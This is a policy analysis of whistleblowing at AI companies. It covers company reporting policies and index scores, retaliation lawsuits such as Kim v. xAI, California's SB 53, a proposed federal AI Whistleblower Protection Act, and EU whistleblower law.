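| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing found |

One item in the 2025 survey shows how much the source of the information matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said that they fully protected disclosures to outsiders when internal channels failed. The question gave accredited journalists as an example, and the Future of Life Institute gave all three companies a score of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media. But OpenAI had added a note saying that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies, which is different from protecting disclosure to the media.

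In 2026 the institute scored OpenAI and Anthropic on their published policies. OpenAI's score for this item fell to 5 and Anthropic's to 0, while Google, still scored on its survey answers, kept its 10. A company that publishes its rules can therefore lose points it would have kept by describing them in a survey. Google may nonetheless have excellent protection for people who speak to the press, and Anthropic may have some in a policy it hasn't published.

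The order of the top three means little. The 2026 index gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, though its policy describes a hotline that offers it. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Google scores 10 on all four AI items, but its score for the group is listed as 9. If the four scores are right, Google's overall score should be about 5.8, which would put it first again.

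The larger differences are more informative. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have fairly detailed rules, whereas DeepSeek and Z.ai have shown outsiders nothing. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies, so AIWI's own assessment is not fully independent of the index.

Meta's rise from 2.2 to 4.7 shows why a company's policy and its behavior should be judged separately. Meta did not answer the 2025 survey but answered the next one. Meanwhile, Meta sought and won an arbitration ruling that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute described Meta's policy as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

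### Should the other companies publish?

As of early June 2026, seven of the nine companies in the index had not published a whistleblowing policy: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some had published parts of one. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it did have a public policy, pointing to its code of conduct, and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. Meta's code of conduct refers to a complaint policy that outsiders cannot read. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. According to the institute, Google, Meta and xAI had not explained by November 2025 why they kept their policies private.

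AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign has been trying to change this since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, notes that most people first try to solve a problem internally. Three quarters of those who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower program had done so. If AI workers behave similarly, most warnings will reach a company's own channel before anyone outside hears them, so the public has an interest in whether that channel works.

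AIWI adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who reported internally first. Comparing this figure with the three quarters suggests that internal reporters face a higher risk of retaliation, though the comparison is rough because the two figures describe different groups of people. One likely reason is that employers cannot easily punish whistleblowers they can't identify.

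The best argument against publishing a reporting policy is that the people who need it can already read it. Meta says its complaint policy is available to the people it covers. Employees or investors could also use a public promise against a company that failed to keep it, so the company's lawyers might insist on vaguer wording, which would leave staff with a worse policy. And a well-written policy could give employees false confidence in a channel that their managers ignore.

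These worries are reasonable, but they do not justify keeping the whole policy secret. A company that fears it could not keep its promises if it published them should probably not make them to its staff. Former employees, job applicants and outside evaluators usually can't open a company's internal pages, and current employees may not want a record on their work computer that they looked up the whistleblowing rules. Publication also lets specialists find mistakes that staff would miss, such as the four SB 53 duties left out of OpenAI's policy. According to the institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are highly transparent about their systems, and many large companies publish annual statistics on reports.

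### What is known about use

Published rules do not show whether anyone uses them. AIWI says Anthropic informally provided information about the use of its reporting channel when METR reviewed the company's compliance with the RSP. AIWI gives no figures and has asked Anthropic to report regularly on use and outcomes. As a step in that direction, Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting system through internal and external reviews, which AIWI considers a first among leading AI companies. OpenAI makes no such promise in its policy.

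The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. If Anthropic announced that it had received none in a year, the reason could be that nobody had breached the RSP, or that people had noticed breaches and fixed them in conversations that did not count as reports. Staff might also not have known about the channel, or not have trusted the officer who receives reports. If the number rose to 20 the following year, the cause could be worse conduct, faster hiring or greater trust.

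Comparing report counts across companies would be even riskier. OpenAI invites concerns about almost any harm from its technology, while Anthropic's channel covers one policy, so OpenAI is likely to receive more reports even if the two are equally careful. OpenAI also wants staff to raise most safety concerns in ordinary meetings, which hotline figures would not include.

A count of reports shows whether employees use a channel, and it is more useful alongside other figures. If most reports are anonymous, employees may be afraid to give their names. If the company upholds none of 30 reports, either the staff are often mistaken or the investigators are not thorough. AIWI would also like companies to publish retaliation rates and to ask people who made reports whether they were satisfied with the process.

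When there are only a few reports, such details could reveal who made them. If a company disclosed that it had received one complaint about biological testing in the spring, the engineer's colleagues could quickly work out who had made it. An outside reviewer could read the files in confidence instead. Anthropic already promises that a third party will review, roughly once a year, whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. If that review covered staff reports, the reviewer could check who handled each one, how long it took, and whether anyone ran the missing test.

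## Dismissed employees who say they were punished for raising safety concerns

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid retaliation in their published reporting policies. But a company that dismisses someone after a safety complaint will nearly always give another reason, and the worker then has to show that the complaint played a part. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is trying to show this in a lawsuit filed in a California court in June 2026 against xAI and its owner, SpaceX. The lawsuit describes in unusual detail who heard Kim's warnings, but it gives only Kim's side.

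### What Kim says xAI's leaders knew

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). He built software that the company used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim alleges that he raised concerns about Grok, xAI's chatbot, from that month until his dismissal:

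| Date | What Kim says he reported | Who he says heard it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok might give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| From June 2025 | Grok was biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
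| August 2025 | A written report on racial discrimination by the model | The legal department, Ba, co-founder Guodong Zhang and safety staff |
| September 12, 2025 | Progress on the bias project | Musk |

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and once said that AI would kill everyone anyway.

The meeting with Musk took place on Friday, September 12. Musk allegedly told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their findings the following week, but on Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during that conversation, and Hendrycks objected to the dismissal. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had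 argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason. Kim wrote to Musk on Monday night asking for his job back, and says he got no reply.

If this is accurate, xAI had the information, because the head of its legal department and its chief executive had both heard the findings directly. Kim's lawyers say that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. That is a little hard to reconcile with Musk's silence after the dismissal.

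The available reports do not include Ba's account. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Claims Journal, 2026). Neither company seems to have answered the allegations publicly since, and no ruling on them has been reported. The most recent public development was in October, when a former xAI engineer, evidently Kim, testified at a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his dismissal (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026).

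A jury would also have reasons for caution. Kim sued three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity was likely to hurt most. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, had named Kim its president the week before. Hendrycks is the main witness to Ba's alleged changes of story, so xAI's lawyers would surely ask about his connection to Kim.

### Turning a safety worry into a legal claim

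Kim makes five legal claims. Two are for retaliation under California's Labor Code, one is for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, and one is for unfair competition. In the fifth, he accuses xAI of breaching its duty of good faith by dismissing him partly to stop his equity from vesting. SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026 and, according to the complaint, took on its liabilities. Kim wants lost pay, compensation for emotional distress and punitive damages.

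The main claim relies on section 1102.5, which seems to cover reports to Ba, the legal department and Musk. The section also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for anyone hired to work on safety.

Kim will have a harder time showing that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking the law. California's SB 53 was not yet in force when he made his reports, so his lawyers cite older laws. One is a federal law against distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but it applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends violence. Another is a California statute on AI and discrimination, and the passage the complaint quotes reads more like a statement of principle than a prohibition.

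The consumer-protection argument looks stronger. Kim says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, and a court could compare the company's advertising with his test results. He would still need to show that he believed this at the time, because lawyers can later find statutes that their client never had in mind. He sent the August report to the legal department, which may help him, since employees usually send things to lawyers when they think the law is involved.

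### How courts infer a motive

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so courts rely heavily on circumstantial evidence. They look at whether whoever decided on the dismissal knew of the complaint, how soon the dismissal followed, whether the employer changed its explanation, and how it treated other employees in similar positions.

The outcome can also depend on who has to prove what. Under a test that courts use for many employment claims, the worker shows some evidence of retaliation, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the worker must then prove that this reason is a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court ruled that a different test applies to claims under section 1102.5. The worker must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has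 to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate reasons. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

Kim's second claim, under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, may give him another advantage. That section creates a presumption in the worker's favor if the employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected activity, though the employer can rebut it. Kim's August report and his meeting with Musk fall within that period.

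Federal law is similar for employees covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that these employees must show that their report contributed to the punishment, but don't have to prove that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent".

These rules help dismissed employees most when the employer had mixed motives. Ba could have been tired of safety complaints, disappointed with the project and embarrassed by Kim's direct access to Musk at the same time. Kim also alleges that the unvested equity was a motive. Under California's test, he could win even if several of these were true, as long as the complaints contributed to his dismissal and xAI could not prove that the other reasons would have been enough to dismiss him. An employer that kept changing its explanation would find that difficult to prove.

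Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation for a safety researcher than for most employees. If an accountant reports fraud once and is fired a week later, the timing strongly suggests retaliation. Kim says he raised concerns in at least six of his last ten months at xAI, so a dismissal at almost any point that summer would have closely followed one of them. xAI could also argue that it tolerated his complaints for nine months and let him work on safety full-time. Kim's best answer is that the update to Musk and the planned demonstration made him a greater threat to Ba.

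At-will employment makes the evidence harder to interpret. An employer generally needs no reason to dismiss someone and may not have written one down, so a thin personnel file proves little. But if Kim gets past the first stage, xAI will need to prove its reasons, and poor records could make that harder.

### The companies' explanations in other cases

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company had accused him of leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent directors a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason he was dismissed rather than warned. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with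 three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

Both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a real confidentiality complaint and treated it more severely because Aschenbrenner had gone to the board. Even if he could prove that, section 1102.5 might not have protected the memo, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

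OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who worked on product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by The Currency. She called the accusation "absolutely false". She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns, and that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", Landymore reported for Futurism.

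Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is true without seeing the colleague's complaint and how OpenAI investigated it. A company must be able to dismiss an executive for discrimination even if she has just criticized a product. Otherwise, raising a concern would protect people from the consequences of unrelated misconduct. But a discrimination accusation also gives a company a convenient way to remove a critic. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to remaining staff.

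Timnit Gebru says Google dismissed her, but the company says she resigned. Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI and had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. AIWI says she had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. She set conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to colleagues.

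Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Google was entitled to criticize the paper, but the paper's quality alone does not easily explain why the company ended her employment at once. The email and her conditions are better explanations, though both arose from the dispute over the paper. A court would first have asked whether she resigned, because an employee who leaves voluntarily usually has no claim for wrongful dismissal.

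The fourth case differs from Kim's more than its inclusion in an AI safety index suggests. The Future of Life Institute lists William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, as a new whistleblower case from November 2025. Huesman resigned in February 2024 and later sued, alleging that his supervisor had "undermined, marginalized and ultimately blacklisted" him for reporting misconduct that included frequent intoxication at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment. This may well be retaliation, but Google did not dismiss him, and his reports were not about AI safety. Counted alongside Gebru's, the case is some evidence of how Google handles complaints in general, but little evidence of whether it punishes people who warn about its models.

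### Disputes that disappear from view

Many employment contracts require workers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually without a jury or public hearings. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, and some workers may prefer the privacy. But that privacy means other employees, investors and regulators may never learn what the company did.

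A former xAI finance executive's dispute with the company became known partly through xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its answer, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the executive had left xAI because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity there, and that he had recently filed an arbitration demand saying so. OpenAI had an obvious interest in repeating the accusation, and the filing does not show that it is true.

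Eight former SpaceX employees have so far avoided arbitration, but only because their case also involves sexual harassment. They say SpaceX dismissed them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. Lieff Cabraser's *SpaceX Complaint* includes a whistleblower claim under section 1102.5 alongside the harassment claims. Federal law lets people with sexual harassment disputes refuse arbitration even if they agreed to it in advance. In November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the eight could stay in court without first having to "adequately allege" harassment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. Holland (2026) reported in *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses* that the judges split two to one.

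An engineer dismissed only for warning about a dangerous model could not use that exception. Sarbanes-Oxley bars forced arbitration of retaliation claims brought under it, which helps an engineer at a listed company whose warning concerned fraud on investors. Kim has demanded a jury trial, but it is not publicly known whether he signed an arbitration agreement that xAI could ask the court to enforce.

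Even a case that stays in court may end in a confidential settlement. The worker gets money without years of litigation, and the company avoids having its executives questioned under oath. A company that did nothing wrong may also settle to save on legal fees. If Kim settles, outsiders may never find out why Ba dismissed him.

### What AIWI's collection can show

The AI Whistleblower Initiative found more than 70 publicly known disputes and disclosures and had published entries on 22 of them by March 2026, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. It worked from public information and invited the whistleblowers to review their entries, but did not contact the companies. The collection is therefore useful for learning what whistleblowers say happened, but is poor evidence for settling disputes such as Gebru's.

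AIWI reports that most of the named people first raised their concerns internally, and its case table supports this. The table lists Gebru, Jack Poulson at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla and Shane Jones at Microsoft as having reported internally first. It lists the other two cases, Frances Haugen at Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo with the "Right to Warn" signers, as having reported externally. The table therefore does not support the stronger claim in AIWI's announcement that internal channels "were attempted first" across the six cases. The share who reported internally first, four out of six, is close to the three quarters of SEC award winners who did so.

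The anonymous cases provide less evidence about the order in which people reported. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* explains that AIWI selected these 16 from 30 cases between March 2025 and February 2026, and most reached the public through journalists. Some are whistleblowing only in a loose sense. The sources for a story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon included senior Pentagon officials, and another entry draws on more than 250 interviews by a Wall Street Journal reporter. AIWI observes that anonymous cases now far outnumber named ones, but this may partly reflect how reporters normally work.

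The larger problem is selection. Suppose ten people at one company report safety concerns, and managers ignore four of them, who then go to the press. At another company, a thousand people report concerns, and managers also ignore four, who go to the press. Each company would add four cases to the collection, although the first ignored 40% of reports and the second 0.4%. All eight people would have reported internally first and been ignored, but their cases couldn't show how often internal reporting fails.

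Public cases of retaliation are also a biased sample, and the bias could go either way. They leave out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, which makes companies look worse than they are. They also leave out dismissed employees who settled and agreed to keep quiet, which makes companies look better. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic between the summer and winter 2025 editions of its index, which is as hard to interpret as a year in which a company receives no internal reports.

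AIWI's finding that all six named cases had some impact on the company has a similar weakness, because a disclosure that changed nothing is less likely to be remembered. "Impact" also includes public scrutiny, which almost any famous case attracts. Outcomes for the individuals varied more. Jones still works at Microsoft, while Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

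Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that a government program for AI would probably work better if it offered rewards and protection. That is plausible, but they studied people who had spoken up, and the program would also need to persuade people who had stayed silent. Measuring how often companies punish employees for safety reports would require records of the reports that never became public, and companies hold most of those records.

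## Whistleblower law for AI workers in California, Washington and Brussels

California's SB 53 protects some AI workers who report grave dangers, even if their company has broken no law. It also requires the state's attorney general to report every year, from January 1, 2027, on the warnings that AI workers have sent to his office. Congress has been considering a broader bill since May 2025 but has not passed it. The European Union relies on a general whistleblowing law, which has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

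### Who SB 53 protects

The whistleblower provisions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

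Only a "covered employee" gets the new rights, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a harmful loss of control over a model. This definition clearly includes someone who tests models for biological risks and excludes someone who sells subscriptions, but it is unclear whether it covers many engineers. For example, a person who maintains the software used to train every model might be the first to notice a danger without being responsible for assessing it. Contractors are not employees, and the law does not mention former employees.

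A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as the company not following its published safety framework. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in the company's share price.

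The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not cover dangers from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. An employee who objected to a legal military use of a model would therefore have no claim about danger under SB 53.

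The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but does not have to be right. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, outside auditors or foreign regulators.

### Two warnings to the attorney general

Suppose a tester at a large developer finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, giving help that no textbook or search engine provides. The managers plan to launch it on schedule. The tester writes to the attorney general, and the company fires the tester two weeks later.

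SB 53 covers this warning because assessing such risks is the tester's job, one outbreak could kill more than 50 people, and the law protects reports to the attorney general. The tester does not have to name a law that the company broke.

In court, the burden of proof would be the same as under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Once the tester showed that the letter had probably contributed to the dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence of another sufficient reason. The tester could also ask for a temporary order while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider whether the dismissal might frighten colleagues into silence before deciding whether to grant it. An appeal would not suspend the order. If the tester won, the court could make the company pay their legal fees.

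Suppose an engineer working on a companion chatbot sees evidence that it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. The engineer thinks it may contribute to 60 deaths a year, writes to the attorney general and loses the job. SB 53 would probably not protect this engineer, whose work does not involve critical safety incidents. Even if the work did, the deaths would not happen in a single incident, and encouraging self-harm is hard to fit into any of the three categories. The engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers only suspected violations of law.

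Given the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, warnings like the engineer's may well be more common than warnings like the tester's.

Some warnings would be hard to classify. An OpenAI employee who feared in June 2026 that agents might break out of their test environment could have pointed to the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that one such attack could injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm. A court would judge the warning by what the employee could reasonably have foreseen, not by what happened, but few employees would want to risk their jobs on the court's decision.

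Sayidali and colleagues criticize SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this catastrophic threshold. The criticism is correct for reports of dangers, but an employee who reports a violation of the law's transparency rules does not have to show that anyone might be hurt.

### What large developers must do

Large developers must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The developer must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response.

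At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This rule is valuable because it means a manager cannot lawfully keep a report from the board for long. However, it does not cover the outside bodies that some companies have set up. Anthropic's trustees are not company directors, so the law does not entitle them to see the reports. Zico Kolter should see OpenAI's reports, but only because a separate agreement gives him the same information as the company's directors.

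Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. It can post a notice in the workplace, as long as new and remote staff get an equivalent one, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. OpenAI's policy does not promise a yearly notice, but the company would still comply if it had used the first option.

SB 53's whistleblower duties are harder to enforce than the rest of the law. The attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance, fails to report a serious incident or fails to follow its own framework. Retaliation and failure to run the anonymous channel are not on that list. Employees mostly have to enforce those rules themselves, and an employee who reported anonymously and never got a monthly update would probably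 have to reveal their identity to sue. The attorney general might be able to use California's unfair competition law instead, as he has against OpenAI, but nobody has yet tried this with the whistleblower provisions.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. OpenAI could no longer use an exit agreement to keep a safety researcher from writing to the attorney general, though this law would still allow it to ask the researcher not to criticize the company in the press.

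### Late amendments and industry lobbying

Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Assembly made its major amendments on September 5, 2025, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill 24 days later. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) also criticized the law but credited it with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

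The best reply to the criticism is that employees who are not covered keep their rights under section 1102.5, and the statute expressly includes among these the right to report violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company has skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report it with legal protection.

This answers the critics only where the company has broken a rule. When the same engineer discovers a catastrophic danger that no rule forbids, the law protects only colleagues in safety jobs who report it. If SB 53 had been in force when Devin Kim worked at xAI, the company could have argued that it did not cover his early warnings about biological weapons, because he had not yet joined the safety team full-time. One argument for the restriction is that safety staff are best able to judge such dangers. A narrow definition may also discourage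 mistaken reports, but the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with most badly founded ones.

A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. The positions also apply to the whole bill, which mostly concerns published frameworks and incident reports, so they do not show that any group objected to protecting whistleblowers.

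In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI instead asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea. The state may let a developer follow equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but the whistleblower provisions still apply.

Companies' most serious argument against laws like this is that reports could expose trade secrets. An employee may have to explain how a model works to show why it is dangerous, and any official who reads the explanation could leak it. To limit this risk, SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets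 and security. Given these precautions, the argument has little force against SB 53.

Employees also worry about revealing trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester who warned about the virus was reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 would forbid the company to retaliate, but the tester might still want a lawyer's advice before attaching the model's technical documents to the letter.

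### What the attorney general's first summary can show

No public case seems to have tested SB 53's whistleblower provisions by early December 2026. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI that November relied on other laws.

The California attorney general's first summary, due from January 1, 2027, goes to the legislature and the governor. It must combine the reports, remove identifying details, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a worker's confidentiality. It includes only reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. Reports made inside a company will not appear unless someone also sent them to the state, so the summary will provide little evidence of whether the companies' own channels work. If his office received only two or three reports, it might not be able to describe them without revealing who sent them.

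California's Department of Technology must also recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Its review does not include the definition of a covered employee.

### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and two other Republicans introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with three Democrats, including Chris Coons. Coons's office says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that the bill protects people who disclose violations of law or "failures to respond to substantial dangers" from AI. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses, a protection that might have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner.

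The danger must be "substantial and specific", the standard that already applies to federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the standard to Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that too few officers were patrolling a parkway where accidents had increased. The court held that her warning was protected. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be.

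Under that standard, the engineer worried about the chatbot would have a reasonable case, since 60 deaths a year is a much greater danger than a poorly patrolled road. But according to Coons's summary, the employee has to report a failure to respond to the danger, so a company might argue that it was already working on the problem. The dispute would then be about whether its response was good enough.

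The bill and SB 53 differ in several other ways:

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not passed |
| People protected | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees, and independent contractors according to PolicyRisk |
| Dangers covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security |
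| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and some colleagues | Congress, the Justice Department and superiors, according to LegisLetter |
| First step for a punished worker | Lawsuit in state court | Complaint to the Labor Department |
| Main remedies | Court orders, legal fees and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |
| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Barred |

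Some of this table's details about the federal bill come from unofficial summaries. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that a worker could sue in federal court if the Labor Department did not act, and that a contract could not waive the worker's rights. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* also describes the double back pay.

The ban on forced arbitration may be the most useful difference for a dismissed engineer. California could not easily have added such a ban to SB 53 because federal arbitration law generally overrides state attempts to restrict these agreements, whereas Congress can make an exception to its own law.

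The bill's protection for outside evaluators is less clear. According to PolicyRisk, another unofficial summary, the bill covers independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test models. Both could be right if an individual contractor qualifies but a person employed by a testing organization does not. Gitau and colleagues add that the bill may not protect employees who report violations of state AI law. An engineer who told Congress that a company had broken SB 53 might therefore have to rely on California's protection.

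The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. According to LegisLetter, as of June 2026 the Senate had taken no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

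In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing an amendment to the defense authorization bill, which senators often use to advance other measures because Congress passes one every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment on June 24 among hundreds submitted, and records that it "was ordered to lie on the table". This means the Senate could still take it up, not that the Senate had rejected it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment was nearly identical to the original bill but extended protection to contractors as well as employees. According to PolicyRisk's summary, however, the original bill already covered contractors, so the two accounts conflict unless the amendment covers a wider group of them.

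The amendment's prospects look poor. Grassley and Coons submitted it eight days after the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill on June 16. The House passed its own version on July 22, and on December 8 the committee released a bill negotiated from the two (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The amendment could be in the negotiated bill only if the negotiators added it or the House had passed something similar, and the committee's announcement does not mention it. The negotiated bill still needed final approval.

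The third proposal is one section of a much larger discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated June 2. The section would ban retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would also set federal rules on transparency and independent audits. In August, Sayidali and colleagues praised its whistleblower protections, but less fully than those in Grassley's bill. It was still a draft then, and Congress does not appear to have voted on it since.

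The draft also has a section on "federalization", which suggests that federal rules would replace some state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so workers could gain a federal protection but lose parts of California's, including the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Whether they would be better off overall depends on the final wording.

### Reporting to Brussels

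The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules from August 2, 2026. Before then, AI workers were protected only if their reports also concerned another covered field, such as product safety or data protection.

The directive covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may go straight to an authority, and they may go to the public as a last resort or if the danger seems imminent.

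Workers have less to prove in court in the EU than in California. Once they show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive also allows people to reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose a breach.

The directive formally protects only reports of breaches of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. A developer that knew of such a danger and did nothing would probably be breaking the law, so an employee could report the danger as a breach. European law also has no threshold of 50 deaths in one incident, so the engineer worried about the chatbot might have a better case in Dublin than in San Francisco.

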